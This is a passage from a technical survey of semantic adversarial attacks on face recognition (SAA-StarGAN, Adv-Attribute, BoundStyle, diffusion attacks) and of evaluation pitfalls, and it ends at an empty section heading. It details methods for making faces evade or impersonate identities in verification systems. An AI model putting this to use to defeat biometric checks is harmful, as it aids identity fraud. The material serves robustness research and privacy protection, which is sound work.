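Trying 17 attributes in turn is wasteful if only a few of them matter for a particular face. Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, proposed SAA-StarGAN, which ranks the attributes before it attacks. StarGAN changes each attribute $a_i$ separately, giving an edited picture $x_{a_i}^*$. A verification model F then computes the embeddings of the original and the edited face, and the attack compares them by cosine similarity:

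$$S_{a_i}=\frac{F(x)\cdot F(x_{a_i}^*)}{\|F(x)\|\,\|F(x_{a_i}^*)\|}$$

A lower similarity means the edit moved the embedding further. If adding glasses gave 0.71, adding a fringe 0.83 and adding a smile 0.94, the attack would start with the glasses. Khedr and colleagues also tried retraining the verification network to recognise attributes and ranking each edit by how much it changes the predicted probability of its attribute. That ranking measures how clearly the attribute changed, which may have little to do with identity.

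The distance an edit moves the embedding is a sensible criterion on its own for dodging but a weaker one for impersonation, because the embedding can move far without getting closer to the target identity.

After ranking, SAA-StarGAN gives the photograph and the top attribute to StarGAN's encoder and takes feature maps from two different layers, a convolutional layer and a residual block. An attention module, a small network that judges which features matter, proposes starting weights β for mixing them:

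$$f^*=\beta\cdot f^*_{\text{conv}}+(1-\beta)\cdot f^*_{\text{res}}$$

The search then adjusts β to bring the embedding closer to the target's or, for dodging, to push it away from the attacker's own. The formula is almost the same as SemanticAdv's, but both feature maps here come from the edited face, so no value of β recovers the unedited photograph. The attack can also change the top two attributes together. Khedr and colleagues stopped at two because some faces with more edits looked unrealistic. In a black-box setting, without gradients, they go down the ranked list and try different mixing weights until the target model makes an error.

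### StyleGAN has directions instead of sliders

StyleGAN, a generator known for sharp, high-resolution faces, has no attribute vector. A small network converts a random latent code into a second vector, which StyleGAN uses to compute "style" values that control every layer of the image-generating network. Separate noise inputs add fine random detail. The early layers control the overall arrangement, and the later ones control colour and texture. In a model trained on bedrooms, for example, the early styles set the camera's viewpoint and the middle ones determine the furniture.

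Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers by changing the style and noise values directly. They used the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does with pixels, and usually needed 2 to 10 steps, with no limit on how far the picture could change. Changing the noise generally caused errors more easily than changing the style, although it barely alters what a person sees.

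To attack a given person's photograph in this way, the attacker first has to find the inputs that make StyleGAN reproduce it, a step called GAN inversion. Poursaeed and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the style and noise values until the generated picture looked as close as possible to the photograph. Another method is to train an encoder that estimates the latent code in one pass, which is faster but usually less exact. The accuracy of the inversion limits how closely the attacked image can resemble the original face.

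Even without attribute inputs, researchers can find directions in StyleGAN's latent space that correspond to attributes. Adding one such vector to the code of a face might give it a moustache. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, took a set of these directions $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and added a learned noise vector $n_i$ to each. If m is the latent code of the original face, the attacked face is

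$$\hat{x}=G\Big(m+\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i+n_i)\Big)$$

A separate small network produces the noise for each attribute. Its input is the difference between the attacker's and the target's facial features in a middle layer of a face-recognition model, so the noise depends on who is impersonating whom.

The noise could easily overwhelm the attribute. With $v_i=z_i+n_i$ for the noisy direction, Jia and colleagues limited it with a "stealthy" loss:

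$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stea}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda_1\big(1-\cos(z_i,v_i)\big)+\lambda_2\|v_i\|_2\Big]$$

The cosine term keeps the noisy direction roughly aligned with the attribute's own direction, and the other term keeps the edit small. Both terms penalize departures without setting a fixed limit, so a large departure remains possible if it helps the attack enough.

### Balancing stealth against attack strength

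The attack loss in Adv-Attribute falls as the altered face becomes more similar to the target in embedding space. It often conflicts with the stealthy loss, and a fixed pair of weights for the two can let one dominate. Jia and colleagues recalculate the weights at every step. From the gradients $g_{\text{stea}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ of the two losses, they find the shortest vector that a weighted average can produce:

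$$\min_{c_1\le\omega\le 1-c_2}\big\|\omega\,g_{\text{stea}}+(1-\omega)\,g_{\text{adv}}\big\|_2^2$$

The stealthy loss gets weight ω and the attack loss gets 1 − ω, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set a minimum weight for each. If $g_{\text{stea}}=(2,0)$ and $g_{\text{adv}}=(0,1)$, and both minimums are low enough not to matter, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which give the vector (0.4, 0.8). This vector's dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step against it reduces both losses at the same rate. The longer gradient gets the smaller weight, which keeps it from dominating the step. If the gradients were (2, 0) and (−1, 0), weights of one third and two thirds would cancel them completely. At such a point, no small step can make the face stealthier without weakening the attack, or strengthen the attack without making the face less stealthy.

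Adv-Attribute also selects an attribute to update at each step. It estimates how much each attribute would increase the similarity to the target, given the edits to the others, and updates the noise network of the one with the largest gain. Unlike the ranking in SAA-StarGAN, this selection accounts for the direction of movement and can change as the face changes.

### BoundStyle searches the whole latent code

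Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, dropped the named directions. Their attack, BoundStyle, may move the latent code of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, in any direction, as long as it doesn't move too far. It has three stages:

1. Invert the photograph. An encoder proposes a latent code l, and gradient descent then refines it for 150 steps.
2. Tune the generator to the face. A method called pivotal tuning keeps l in place and adjusts StyleGAN3's own weights, here for 125 steps, so that G(l) reproduces the photograph more closely and nearby codes still give usable edits.
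3. Search for a small change δ to the code that makes the verification model fail.

BoundStyle is a dodging attack. Let $x_e$ be another photograph of the same person that the system already has on file. With C for the cropping and alignment and F for the network that computes embeddings, the search minimises

$$L_{\text{atk}}=\mathrm{sim}\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\,F(C(x_e))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\beta$$

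This β is a radius that limits the distance from the original code. It is unrelated to the β in SemanticAdv, which is the array of 200,704 mixing weights.

The search closely follows PGD. It starts from a random point inside the ball, moves against the gradient g, and shrinks δ back to length β if it has become too long:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty},\qquad \delta\leftarrow\beta\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \text{ if }\ \|\delta\|_2>\beta$$

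Suppose a latent code has only two entries, with α = β = 1, δ = (0.3, 0.1) and g = (−0.5, 0.25). Dividing g by its largest absolute entry gives (−1, 0.5), and subtracting this from δ gives (1.3, −0.4). This point is about 1.36 from the centre, so it is scaled down to length 1, which gives about (0.96, −0.29). The step moves each entry in proportion to its gradient, whereas PGD's sign function would have moved both by the same amount.

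Shapira and colleagues used 30 steps and radii from 1 to 3, avoiding larger radii to preserve the person's identity. They set the step size equal to the radius. With steps this long in a latent space with many dimensions, nearly every update will probably land outside the ball, so the search mostly covers different directions at the maximum distance. Unlike a pixel budget, a latent radius doesn't directly limit how much any part of the picture can change.

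The changes follow patterns even though nobody chooses an attribute in advance. Shapira and colleagues collected the δ vectors from attacks with a radius of 3 and used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which they varied. They then examined the five faces that best matched each direction. The leading direction made people look older, with thinner hair and more beard. The next four changed the lighting and nose shape, smoothed the skin, turned the head and altered the width of the face. These labels are the researchers' interpretation of a few examples, and a single attack can combine several directions.

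### The same search with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. If the steps are deterministic, an attacker can run them in reverse to turn a photograph into a code that the model can decode back into a picture, much as GAN inversion does for a GAN. *DiffProtect* (2023) used a diffusion model to make adversarial faces that protect photographs from unwanted recognition. Le and Carlsson (2025) developed two attacks for the same purpose in *DiffPrivate*.

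Their edit-based attack uses a diffusion autoencoder, which stores a face as two codes. A semantic code holds high-level properties such as age and expression, and another code holds the remaining detail. The attack leaves the detail alone and mixes the semantic codes of the user and of a target person:

$$z=(1-\alpha)\odot z_{\text{user}}+\alpha\odot z_{\text{tgt}}$$

Le and Carlsson printed the two weights the other way round, but they start α at zero and describe this as no mixing, which is true only of the version above. Adam adjusts α to bring the embedding closer to the target's, while an extra loss keeps points such as the eyes and mouth in place. SemanticAdv also mixes two versions feature by feature, but both show the same person, whereas this attack mixes in somebody else's face. Le and Carlsson acknowledged that their attack tends to push the identity towards the target. If the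 resulting face really does look like the target, a recognition system that accepts it has hardly made an error.

Le and Carlsson's perturbation-based attack is closer to BoundStyle. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture into a smaller latent and denoises it there. Reversing the denoising steps and running them forward again doesn't restore the original face accurately. Le and Carlsson correct this with null-text inversion, which keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector that represents an empty text prompt until the denoising retraces its path. The Adam optimizer then changes the latent to bring the face's embedding closer to the target's. A mask confines the changes to important parts of the face, and another loss preserves its structure. The search runs for at most 250 iterations. They test the picture on a separate recognition model after 50 and 100 iterations, and stop early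 if it fools that model too.

The original diffusion attack has no norm limit, so Shapira and colleagues added one to compare it with BoundStyle. They capped the change to the latent at an $l_2$ distance of between 1 and 6. The diffusion attack is slow because it has to work through the denoising steps. It took about 79 seconds per image, compared with about 8 for BoundStyle on the same graphics card.

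*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) optimizes the model instead of the latent. It adds a fixed amount of noise to the photograph's latent and trains small extra weight matrices, called LoRA adapters, inside the denoising network until the restored face matches the target's embedding. Each source-target pair needs its own adapters. BoundStyle's pivotal tuning also changes a generator's weights for one photograph, but only to reproduce the face accurately before the attack begins.

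| Attack | What the search varies | What limits the change | Does the change have a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 200,704 weights that mix the original and edited features | Weights between 0 and 1, plus a smoothness penalty | The edit does, such as blond hair, but the pattern of weights doesn't |
| SAA-StarGAN | The choice of attribute, and weights that mix two layers of the edited face | Weights between 0 and 1, and at most two attributes at once | The edit does, but the weights don't |
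| Adv-Attribute | Noise added to StyleGAN's attribute directions | Penalties on the angle and length of each noisy direction | The attribute does, but the noise doesn't |
| BoundStyle | The whole StyleGAN3 latent code | An $l_2$ ball with a radius of 1 to 3 | Not in advance, though the main directions resemble ageing, lighting and pose |
| DiffPrivate, edit-based | Weights that mix the semantic codes of two people | A loss on facial landmarks | Only loosely, as a resemblance to the target |
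| DiffPrivate, perturbation-based | The Stable Diffusion latent | A mask and a structure loss, with no norm limit in the original | No |
| DiffAttack | Adapter weights inside the denoising network | The small size of the adapters and a fixed amount of added noise | No |

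## Does the generator keep the edited face among realistic face images?

A conditional generator limits edited faces to the images it can output, but some of those images are not realistic faces. Researchers often assume that realistic images occupy a small part of pixel space, called the image manifold. Joshi and colleagues called the generator a "projection operator", reasoning that its outputs approximate the part of the manifold that contains valid edits of a photograph.

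How realistic the edited face is affects what we can conclude from an attack. If a gender classifier fails on a realistic picture of a woman with glasses, it will probably fail on some real photographs of women with glasses too. A failure on a picture that no camera could have produced may never occur in ordinary use.

### Projecting onto the range and searching within it

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can output. To project an image x onto the range is to find the output nearest to it:

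$$\pi(x)=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used this operation as a defence. They trained a GAN on clean images and replaced every input image with its projection before classifying it. They expected clean images to lie close to the GAN's range and adversarial ones further away, so projection would remove most of the adversarial noise. They also used the distance between an image and its projection to detect attacks.

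Finding the exact nearest output is too hard in practice, so Defense-GAN runs gradient descent from several random codes and keeps the closest result. With 200 steps from each of 10 starting codes, one handwritten-digit classifier was 98.8% accurate under a white-box FGSM attack, compared with 21.7% without the defence. After too many steps, however, the GAN started to reproduce some of the adversarial noise, so its range evidently included images with traces of that noise.

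An attribute attack searches only among the generator's outputs, so it doesn't need to project a picture onto the nearest one. For example, if pictures had only two pixels and pixel values had no limits, each picture would be a point in a plane. A generator with one attribute value a and outputs G(a) = (2a, a) would have a straight line as its range. The picture (5, 5) is not on that line. Projecting it means choosing a to minimise (2a − 5)² + (a − 5)², which gives a = 3 and the picture (6, 3). An attribute attack might instead start at a = 2, which gives the picture (4, 2), and vary a to move along the line until the classifier's answer changes.

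Suppose a pixel-norm attack moves (4, 2) to (5, 5). The shift of (1, 3) is the sum of (2, 1), which runs along the line, and (−1, 2), which is at right angles to it. Projecting (5, 5) onto the line gives (6, 3), which removes the (−1, 2) part and keeps the (2, 1) part. Defense-GAN can therefore reduce only the harm that comes from the part it removes.

The word "projection" does fit one step of the attribute attack. The chain rule keeps only the part of the pixel gradient that runs along the range. If the pixel gradient is (1, 3), the derivative with respect to a is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and the part at right angles to the range contributes nothing. On a straight line, this is the same as stepping in pixel space and projecting the result back, apart from the step size. A real generator's range is curved, so the two match only for very small steps. In either case the result lies in the range,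 but that part of the range may contain unrealistic pictures.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) use the word "manifold" even more loosely. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, they argue that pixel gradients pull an attack off the manifold, and they add a "manifold anchoring projector" to pull it back. The projector can be a diffusion model or a simple operation such as resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. They acknowledge that the simple operations only approximate a return to the manifold. Resizing smooths away fine noise, but it doesn't turn an image that isn't a face into one.

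### Why the range differs from the set of real faces

The generator cannot reproduce most photographs exactly, so the attack has to start from an imperfect copy. Lample and colleagues asked online workers whether small face pictures were real photographs. In the eyeglasses test, the workers judged 88.6% of the real photographs to be real, compared with 78.8% of the Fader Network's unedited copies and 45.3% of the pictures in which it had added or removed glasses.

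StyleGAN's faces are much more convincing to people, but they also differ measurably from photographs. In *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*, Li, Wang and colleagues trained two detectors to distinguish these faces from real ones, and the detectors reached accuracies of 97% and 93%.

Li and colleagues then searched StyleGAN's latent codes and noise inputs for faces that the detectors would classify as real. Detection fell to 0%, and most faces needed only one or two steps, with negligible visible changes. The new faces were not necessarily closer to real photographs, because the search looked for images that fooled the detectors and did not measure realism. The result also shows that a generator can produce adversarial changes that people can barely see, so an image from StyleGAN's range can be adversarial in much the same way as one with added pixel noise.

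A generator with entangled attributes can change a face's true label while keeping the face realistic. If a request for blond hair turns a man into a believable woman, the picture is still on the manifold of realistic faces, but it is no use against a gender classifier because the correct label has changed. The attack has to stay within the part of the manifold where the original label still holds.

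The attack can also give the generator inputs unlike any used in training. Joshi and colleagues let the search set Fader Networks' attribute values anywhere from −3 to 3, although training had used only 0 and 1. A Fader Network's discriminator checks only the internal code, not the finished picture, so training did not test whether edited faces looked realistic, even at 0 or 1. With AttGAN, an attribute that starts at 0 or 1 can end up anywhere between −1 and 2.

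Joshi and colleagues published several edited faces that the classifier still labelled correctly despite severe artefacts. They interpreted this as a sign that the classifier tolerates large changes to attributes, but the images also show that their limits on the edits allowed clearly unrealistic faces.

Attacks on internal features have the same problem. SemanticAdv gives StarGAN's decoder a mixture of two feature maps, but the decoder received only unmixed ones in training. BoundStyle tunes StyleGAN3 to move its range of outputs closer to the photograph, but the search can still reach a latent code that produces a less realistic image. BoundStyle's limit on distance makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

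### Measuring distance from the manifold

Researchers can't directly test whether adversarial face photographs leave the manifold, because nobody knows where that manifold is. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore introduces FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates by known amounts. The paper also uses EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and small CelebA faces labelled male or female.

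They made four claims:

1. Ordinary pixel-norm adversarial examples leave the manifold.
2. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
3. Mistakes on those on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data, and training on such examples can improve accuracy.
4. Better accuracy on new data need not make a model less robust to pixel-norm attacks.

To test the first claim, they attacked classifiers with PGD and measured the distance from each adversarial image to its projection onto the manifold. On FONTS, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that best reproduced the attacked image. On EMNIST, where the true manifold is unknown, they found the original image's 50 nearest neighbours and projected the attacked image onto the flat space these neighbours span.

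On FONTS, the projection almost always led back to the original image. On both datasets, the distance to the manifold was about as large as the perturbation, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle, like the shift of (−1, 2) in the two-pixel example. This is good evidence that PGD's perturbations mostly point off the manifold, but not that PGD favours right angles, because almost any perturbation chosen without regard to the manifold would give a similar result. In the 784-pixel space of EMNIST images, a perturbation in a random direction would on average have only 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional flat space, so it would end up at a distance from that space of about 97% of its length.

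To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched a latent code, much as BoundStyle later did. The attack looks for a small change ζ to the code z of the original image:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ J\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

They set η to 0.3. Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example also requires y to remain the most probable label under the true data distribution. They tried to ensure this by training a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that the decoder for the digit 8 would generate only 8s. On-manifold examples were much harder to find than pixel-norm ones, and they changed recognizable features, such as the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, both of which were removed.

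These mistakes are arguably generalisation errors. A picture on the manifold has some chance of occurring in the data, so it could have been in the test set. If the classifier gets it wrong, the attacker has found a test error by searching rather than by chance.

The experiments supported this argument. Stutz and colleagues trained the same classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on the test set and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The success rate of the pixel-norm attack barely changed, which is the evidence for the fourth claim. Earlier studies had reported a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but one of them compared different network designs. Stutz and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied the amount of data.

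The evidence is weakest for faces. The CelebA decoder was poor, and most of its supposedly on-manifold faces were not very realistic. More training data still reduced the attack's success on them, but training on such faces helped less than training on the equivalent letters. Whether a mistake on an edited face counts as a generalisation error therefore depends on the quality of the generator. The argument applies much less to a face decoded from an attribute value of 3 than to a believable image of a woman with added glasses.

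### An attack inside a GAN's range

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched a generator's range without starting from a photograph. Their attack looks for two latent codes whose images are nearly identical but receive very different answers from a classifier C:

$$\max_{z,z'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),C(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

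Suppose a real image and its attacked version are at most ε apart, and each is within η of a generator output. By the triangle inequality, those two outputs are at most ε + 2η apart. Any successful attack on a project-then-classify defence must therefore correspond to some pair of outputs within this limit.

Against a CelebA gender classifier, 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, and the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of those. So the classifier can label two of the generator's outputs differently even when the pixel distance between them is tiny. The two faces often differed in meaningful ways, such as a little facial hair or slightly wider eyes. But the attack could use any faces, and it tended to select ones with features of both sexes. The correct label for such borderline faces is unclear, so many of the pairs may not meet the definition that Stutz and colleagues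 used.

None of these pairs fooled the complete defence, which projects each face onto the generator's range before classifying it. Jalal and colleagues attributed this to inexact projection, because gradient descent returned a slightly different face from the one the attack had prepared.

They overcame this problem in a separate attack on Defense-GAN with handwritten digits. They started from the projection of a test image and searched for a nearby GAN output that the classifier would get wrong. At each step, they averaged the loss over 100 random disturbances so that the attack would still work if the projection was slightly inexact. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%, whereas an earlier attack with the same average perturbation size had reduced it only to 55%. With the settings that Samangouei and colleagues recommended, accuracy fell to 5%.

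This works because, as in the two-pixel example, projecting a point that is already on the line doesn't change it. Samangouei and colleagues had assumed that adversarial images lie further from the range than ordinary ones, but that assumption is false when an attacker searches only within the range.

### Pixel noise hidden in "semantic" attacks

An attack can visibly alter a face and still owe its success to faint noise that comes with the edit. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this in DiffPrivate, whose perturbation-based version changes the latent of a diffusion model. They subtracted the original photograph from the attacked one and used a Fourier transform to split the difference Δ into waves of different frequencies. They then calculated how much of its energy lay beyond a given frequency radius r:

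$$E(r)=\frac{\sum_{|k|>r}|\hat\Delta(k)|^2}{\sum_{k}|\hat\Delta(k)|^2}$$

Low frequencies correspond to broad changes such as lighting, and high ones to fine detail. A wave at radius 15 in the frequency spectrum repeats 15 times across the picture. If the picture is 112 pixels wide, each repeat covers about 7.5 pixels, and at radius 30 it covers about 3.7. For BoundStyle, more than 90% of the energy lay within a radius of about 15. For DiffPrivate, the same share took a radius of about 30, so its changes were finer.

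The test measures the spatial scale of the changes, which Shapira and colleagues treated as a sign of whether the changes are meaningful. Larger-scale changes are often more meaningful, but the thin rim of a pair of glasses is a meaningful change with plenty of high-frequency energy, and a smooth pattern of blotches can be meaningless.

Energy also doesn't show which part of the change fooled the model. Suppose an edit changes a third of the picture by 0.3, and the attack also adds noise of 0.03 to every pixel value. The average squared change is about 0.03 for the edit and 0.0009 for the noise, so the noise makes up only 3% of the total energy. Even for BoundStyle, the 10% that the test leaves unexplained could include a complete pixel-norm attack.

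The subtraction also counts the generator's reconstruction errors as part of the attack. If a diffusion model slightly changes skin texture when it rebuilds a photograph, that change is included in DiffPrivate's perturbation. Subtracting the unedited reconstruction instead of the original would isolate the attack's changes.

Besides examining frequencies, Shapira and colleagues found that filters that remove fine noise weakened DiffPrivate far more than BoundStyle, and that adding pixel noise to a model's training made a clear difference only against DiffPrivate. These results are stronger evidence than the frequencies because they show how interfering with the noise affects the attack. Together they make a good case that DiffPrivate depends partly on hidden noise. The case that BoundStyle uses none is weaker, since a filter can miss a smooth pattern that has no visible meaning.

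### Testing the unedited reconstruction

Every study of this kind needs a control in which the generator reconstructs the photograph without editing it and the model under attack is tested on the result. A conditional generator does this when given the photograph's own attributes, and StyleGAN or a diffusion model does it by decoding the recovered latent code unchanged. Errors on these reconstructions come from the generator and should not count as successes for the attack.

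In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 495 of 500 photographs correctly, and only 100 of them are still labeled correctly after an attack. The attack seems to have fooled it on 395 of the 495 faces, or 80%. If the classifier also labels 450 of the unedited reconstructions correctly, including those of the 100 faces that survived the attack, the edits caused 350 errors among those 450 faces, or 78%. If it labels only 150 of the reconstructions correctly, again including those 100, the edits caused 50 errors among 150, or 33%. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the classifier on the unedited reconstructions as a control.

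Qiu and colleagues ran this control for SemanticAdv, but Joshi and colleagues relied on their random edits instead. With AttGAN, random edits of five attributes fooled the classifier on most faces, and the published figures don't show whether the edits caused all of those errors or AttGAN's copying caused some of them.

The same uncertainty affects some of the newer results. At the smallest DiffPrivate budget that Shapira and colleagues tested, a ResNet verification model still accepted 99.1% of same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the same share as before the attack. On VGG-Face, another photo dataset, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 77.4% at the same budget. The VGG-Face pairs may be easier to disrupt, or the diffusion model may reconstruct those photographs less accurately. Running the verification model on reconstructions with the latent unchanged would show how much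 of the drop comes from reconstruction error.

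## Which attack succeeds more often when the attacker knows the model?

An attacker who has the weights and gradients of an undefended face model can fool it almost every time with a well-run pixel-norm attack, and the best attribute attacks succeed nearly as often. In 2019, Joshi and colleagues published a direct comparison in which an attribute attack easily beat PGD. However, they gave PGD such a large budget that its poor result reflects how PGD was run more than which attack is stronger.

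### The 2019 comparison on a gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues attacked a small network with three convolutional layers, a layer of 1,024 units and two outputs, for female and male. They measured its accuracy after each attack on 500 randomly chosen CelebA test photographs. The three pixel-norm attacks had an $l_\infty$ budget of ε = 1.74. The spatial attack, which tries a grid of geometric changes such as rotations and shifts, had no such budget.

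| Attack | Accuracy left | Faces still labelled correctly, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| CW, $l_\infty$ version | 0% | 0 |
| Attribute attack, several attributes | 1% | 5 |
| Attribute attack, one attribute | 14% | 70 |
| PGD | 26.2% | 131 |
| Spatial | 41% | 205 |
| FGSM | 91.6% | 458 |

The table includes only the most successful single-attribute and multi-attribute versions. The 14% accuracy comes from a Fader Network that changes the shape of the nose, while the networks for age and eyeglasses left accuracy at 35% and 52%. Of the ten versions that Joshi and colleagues tested on this classifier, six left accuracy lower than PGD did, and four left it higher. Against an age classifier with the same design, accuracy after the attribute attack ranged from 7% to 70%, depending on the version.

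Joshi and colleagues also give two figures for the gender classifier's accuracy before the attacks, 99.7% in the main text and 95.6% in the appendix, and it is unclear which is right. The difference hardly matters for the attacks that left almost no correct answers, but it matters a lot for FGSM. On the 500 faces, FGSM added about 40 errors if the classifier started at 99.7%, but only 20 if it started at 95.6%.

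The most informative comparison in the table is between CW and the multi-attribute attack, because both use a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss. CW succeeded on five more faces. Joshi and colleagues concluded that restricting an attacker to a few attributes makes the attack weaker than a pixel attack with the same loss.

### A budget that lets the attacker replace the face

Joshi and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so their budget of 1.74 was 87% of the full range. That is about 28 times as large as a common budget for small colour photographs, 8/255, which is about 3% of the range.

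*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to check that their attacks succeed when the budget is very large. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a budget of 1 is enough if they run from −1 to 1. No classifier can do better than guess when every picture is the same.

A budget of 1.74 goes well beyond that. Suppose x is a pixel value in a photograph of a woman and t is the value at the same position in a photograph of a man. If the attacker reduces the second photograph's contrast to 74%, the difference between the two values is at most

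$$|x-0.74\,t|\le 1+0.74=1.74$$

So the attacker could replace the woman's photograph with a slightly faded photograph of the man and stay within the budget. If the classifier labels the faded man "male", the attack counts as a success, even though a person would give the same answer. A faded photograph of a woman would work on all the men. The attacker could therefore reduce accuracy to 0% without exploiting any weakness in the classifier, so CW's perfect score at this budget is little evidence of how robust the classifier is.

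The FGSM result is also puzzling, because a single step of 1.74 would push most values to one end of the scale or the other and leave little of the face, yet the classifier still labeled 91.6% of the pictures correctly. The attack may have used a smaller step than the stated budget. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, since it was designed to illustrate how linearly networks behave, not as a strong test.

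### PGD could have found the same faces

To make the comparison fair, Joshi and colleagues gave the pixel-norm attacks a budget of 1.74, the largest $l_\infty$ distance they measured between the original photographs and the multi-attribute results.

But a single pixel value can determine this distance. If the frame of a pair of glasses changes one pixel value from 0.90 to −0.84, the distance is 1.74, even if most of the picture stays the same. PGD is then allowed to change every value in every photograph by that much. Changing all 196,608 values in a photograph by 1.74 gives an $l_2$ distance of about 772, while glasses that changed 10,000 values by 1 each would give only 100.

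This way of setting the budget also means that PGD was allowed to produce every one of the faces behind the attribute attack's 1% result. If $x_{\text{attr}}$ is such a face, its distance from the original x is at most 1.74, so

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le 1.74} J\big(f(x'),y\big)\ \ge\ J\big(f(x_{\text{attr}}),y\big)$$

The best picture within PGD's budget is at least as damaging as the attribute edit. A pixel-norm attack that searched within that budget well would have reduced accuracy to 1% or less. PGD reduced it only to 26.2%, so it must have missed pictures that would have fooled the classifier. CW confirmed this by finding a successful picture within the same budget for all 500 faces, including the 131 on which PGD failed.

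PGD may have taken too few steps. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack generally needs more steps as the budget grows. With a step size of 1/255 of the pixel range, 100 steps are often enough for a budget of 8/255. But 100 of these steps can move a pixel value by at most 39% of the range, less than half of what Joshi and colleagues allowed. Rerunning the attack with twice as many steps is a simple way to check for this.

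Even CW can make a model look more robust than it is. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced a newer pixel-norm attack and tested it on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened with adversarial training. The new attack typically needed an $l_2$ change of 1.15 to cause an error, while CW needed 3.24, almost three times as much.

The attribute attack could also have been stronger, since its gradient search did worse than ten random draws with five AttGAN attributes. Joshi and colleagues therefore probably underestimated both PGD and some versions of their own attack, and their table's ranking of the two attacks is unreliable.

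### SemanticAdv and CW both reach 100%

Qiu and colleagues compared SemanticAdv, which mixes StarGAN's internal features, with CW on face verification. They chose 1,280 people from CelebA and tried to make each person's photograph pass as a specific other person. They attacked four verification networks whose weights they knew. Both attacks succeeded every time on every network, even at a false positive rate (FPR) of one in ten thousand.

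CW produced one picture per face, while SemanticAdv produced 17, one for each attribute. Qiu and colleagues counted SemanticAdv as successful on a face if any of the 17 pictures worked. They also reported the average success rate across the edits and how often all 17 worked.

| Measure of success | FPR of one in a thousand | FPR of one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| CW, one picture | 100% | 100% |
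| SemanticAdv, at least one of 17 edits works | 100% | 100% |
| SemanticAdv, average edit | 99.0% to 99.99% | 76.6% to 95.6% |
| SemanticAdv, all 17 edits work | 92.0% to 99.8% | 19.8% to 67.0% |

The ranges cover the four networks. At the stricter setting, an attacker who picked one of the 17 attributes at random would succeed less often than one who used CW.

Having many tries can turn a weak attack into a strong one. If each edit worked only 20% of the time and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of 17 worked would be

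$$1-(1-0.2)^{17}\approx 97.7\%$$

The outcomes of different edits to the same face aren't independent. On the network where the average edit worked 76.6% of the time, all 17 edits worked for 19.8% of faces, compared with about 1% at most if the outcomes were independent. Some faces are therefore easy to attack with almost any edit, while several edits fail on others. Trying more edits helps less when the failures are concentrated on the same faces, but at least one of the 17 worked on every face.

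There is a good case for counting the best of several attempts. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this "attack bundling" and illustrated it with two attacks on two pictures. One attack fools the model only on the first picture and the other only on the second, so each has a 50% success rate. An attacker who tries both succeeds on both pictures, so reporting either attack's rate alone would miss half of the model's errors. Bundling assumes that the attacker can check which attempt works before using it, which an attacker with a copy of the model can do.

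The 17 edits therefore fairly test whether an attacker with StarGAN can defeat the model, but they are a poor way to compare the strength of a single edit with a single CW run. Together, the edits could take up to 8,500 optimisation steps, compared with 1,000 for CW. Goodfellow notes that restarting a pixel attack from several random points is also a form of bundling, so CW could have had 17 tries as well. Extra tries were unnecessary here because CW had already succeeded on every face.

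Both attacks succeeded every time, so the success rate can't show which is stronger. CW also had no fixed limit on distortion. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how much distortion each one needs, because the success rate should always be 100%. That would work for CW, but SemanticAdv has no comparable measure of distortion.

SemanticAdv's success here depends on access to the generator's features, since mixing only the attribute vectors worked on at most 0.31% of faces, even at the easier FPR of one in a thousand. Joshi and colleagues also changed only attribute values, and they fooled a gender classifier on almost every face. Their task was much easier because a gender classifier has only one possible wrong answer, while impersonation requires the face to match one particular other person. They could also push attribute values far outside the range used in training,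 while Qiu and colleagues stayed between the original value and the edited one.

### BoundStyle and DiffPrivate in 2026

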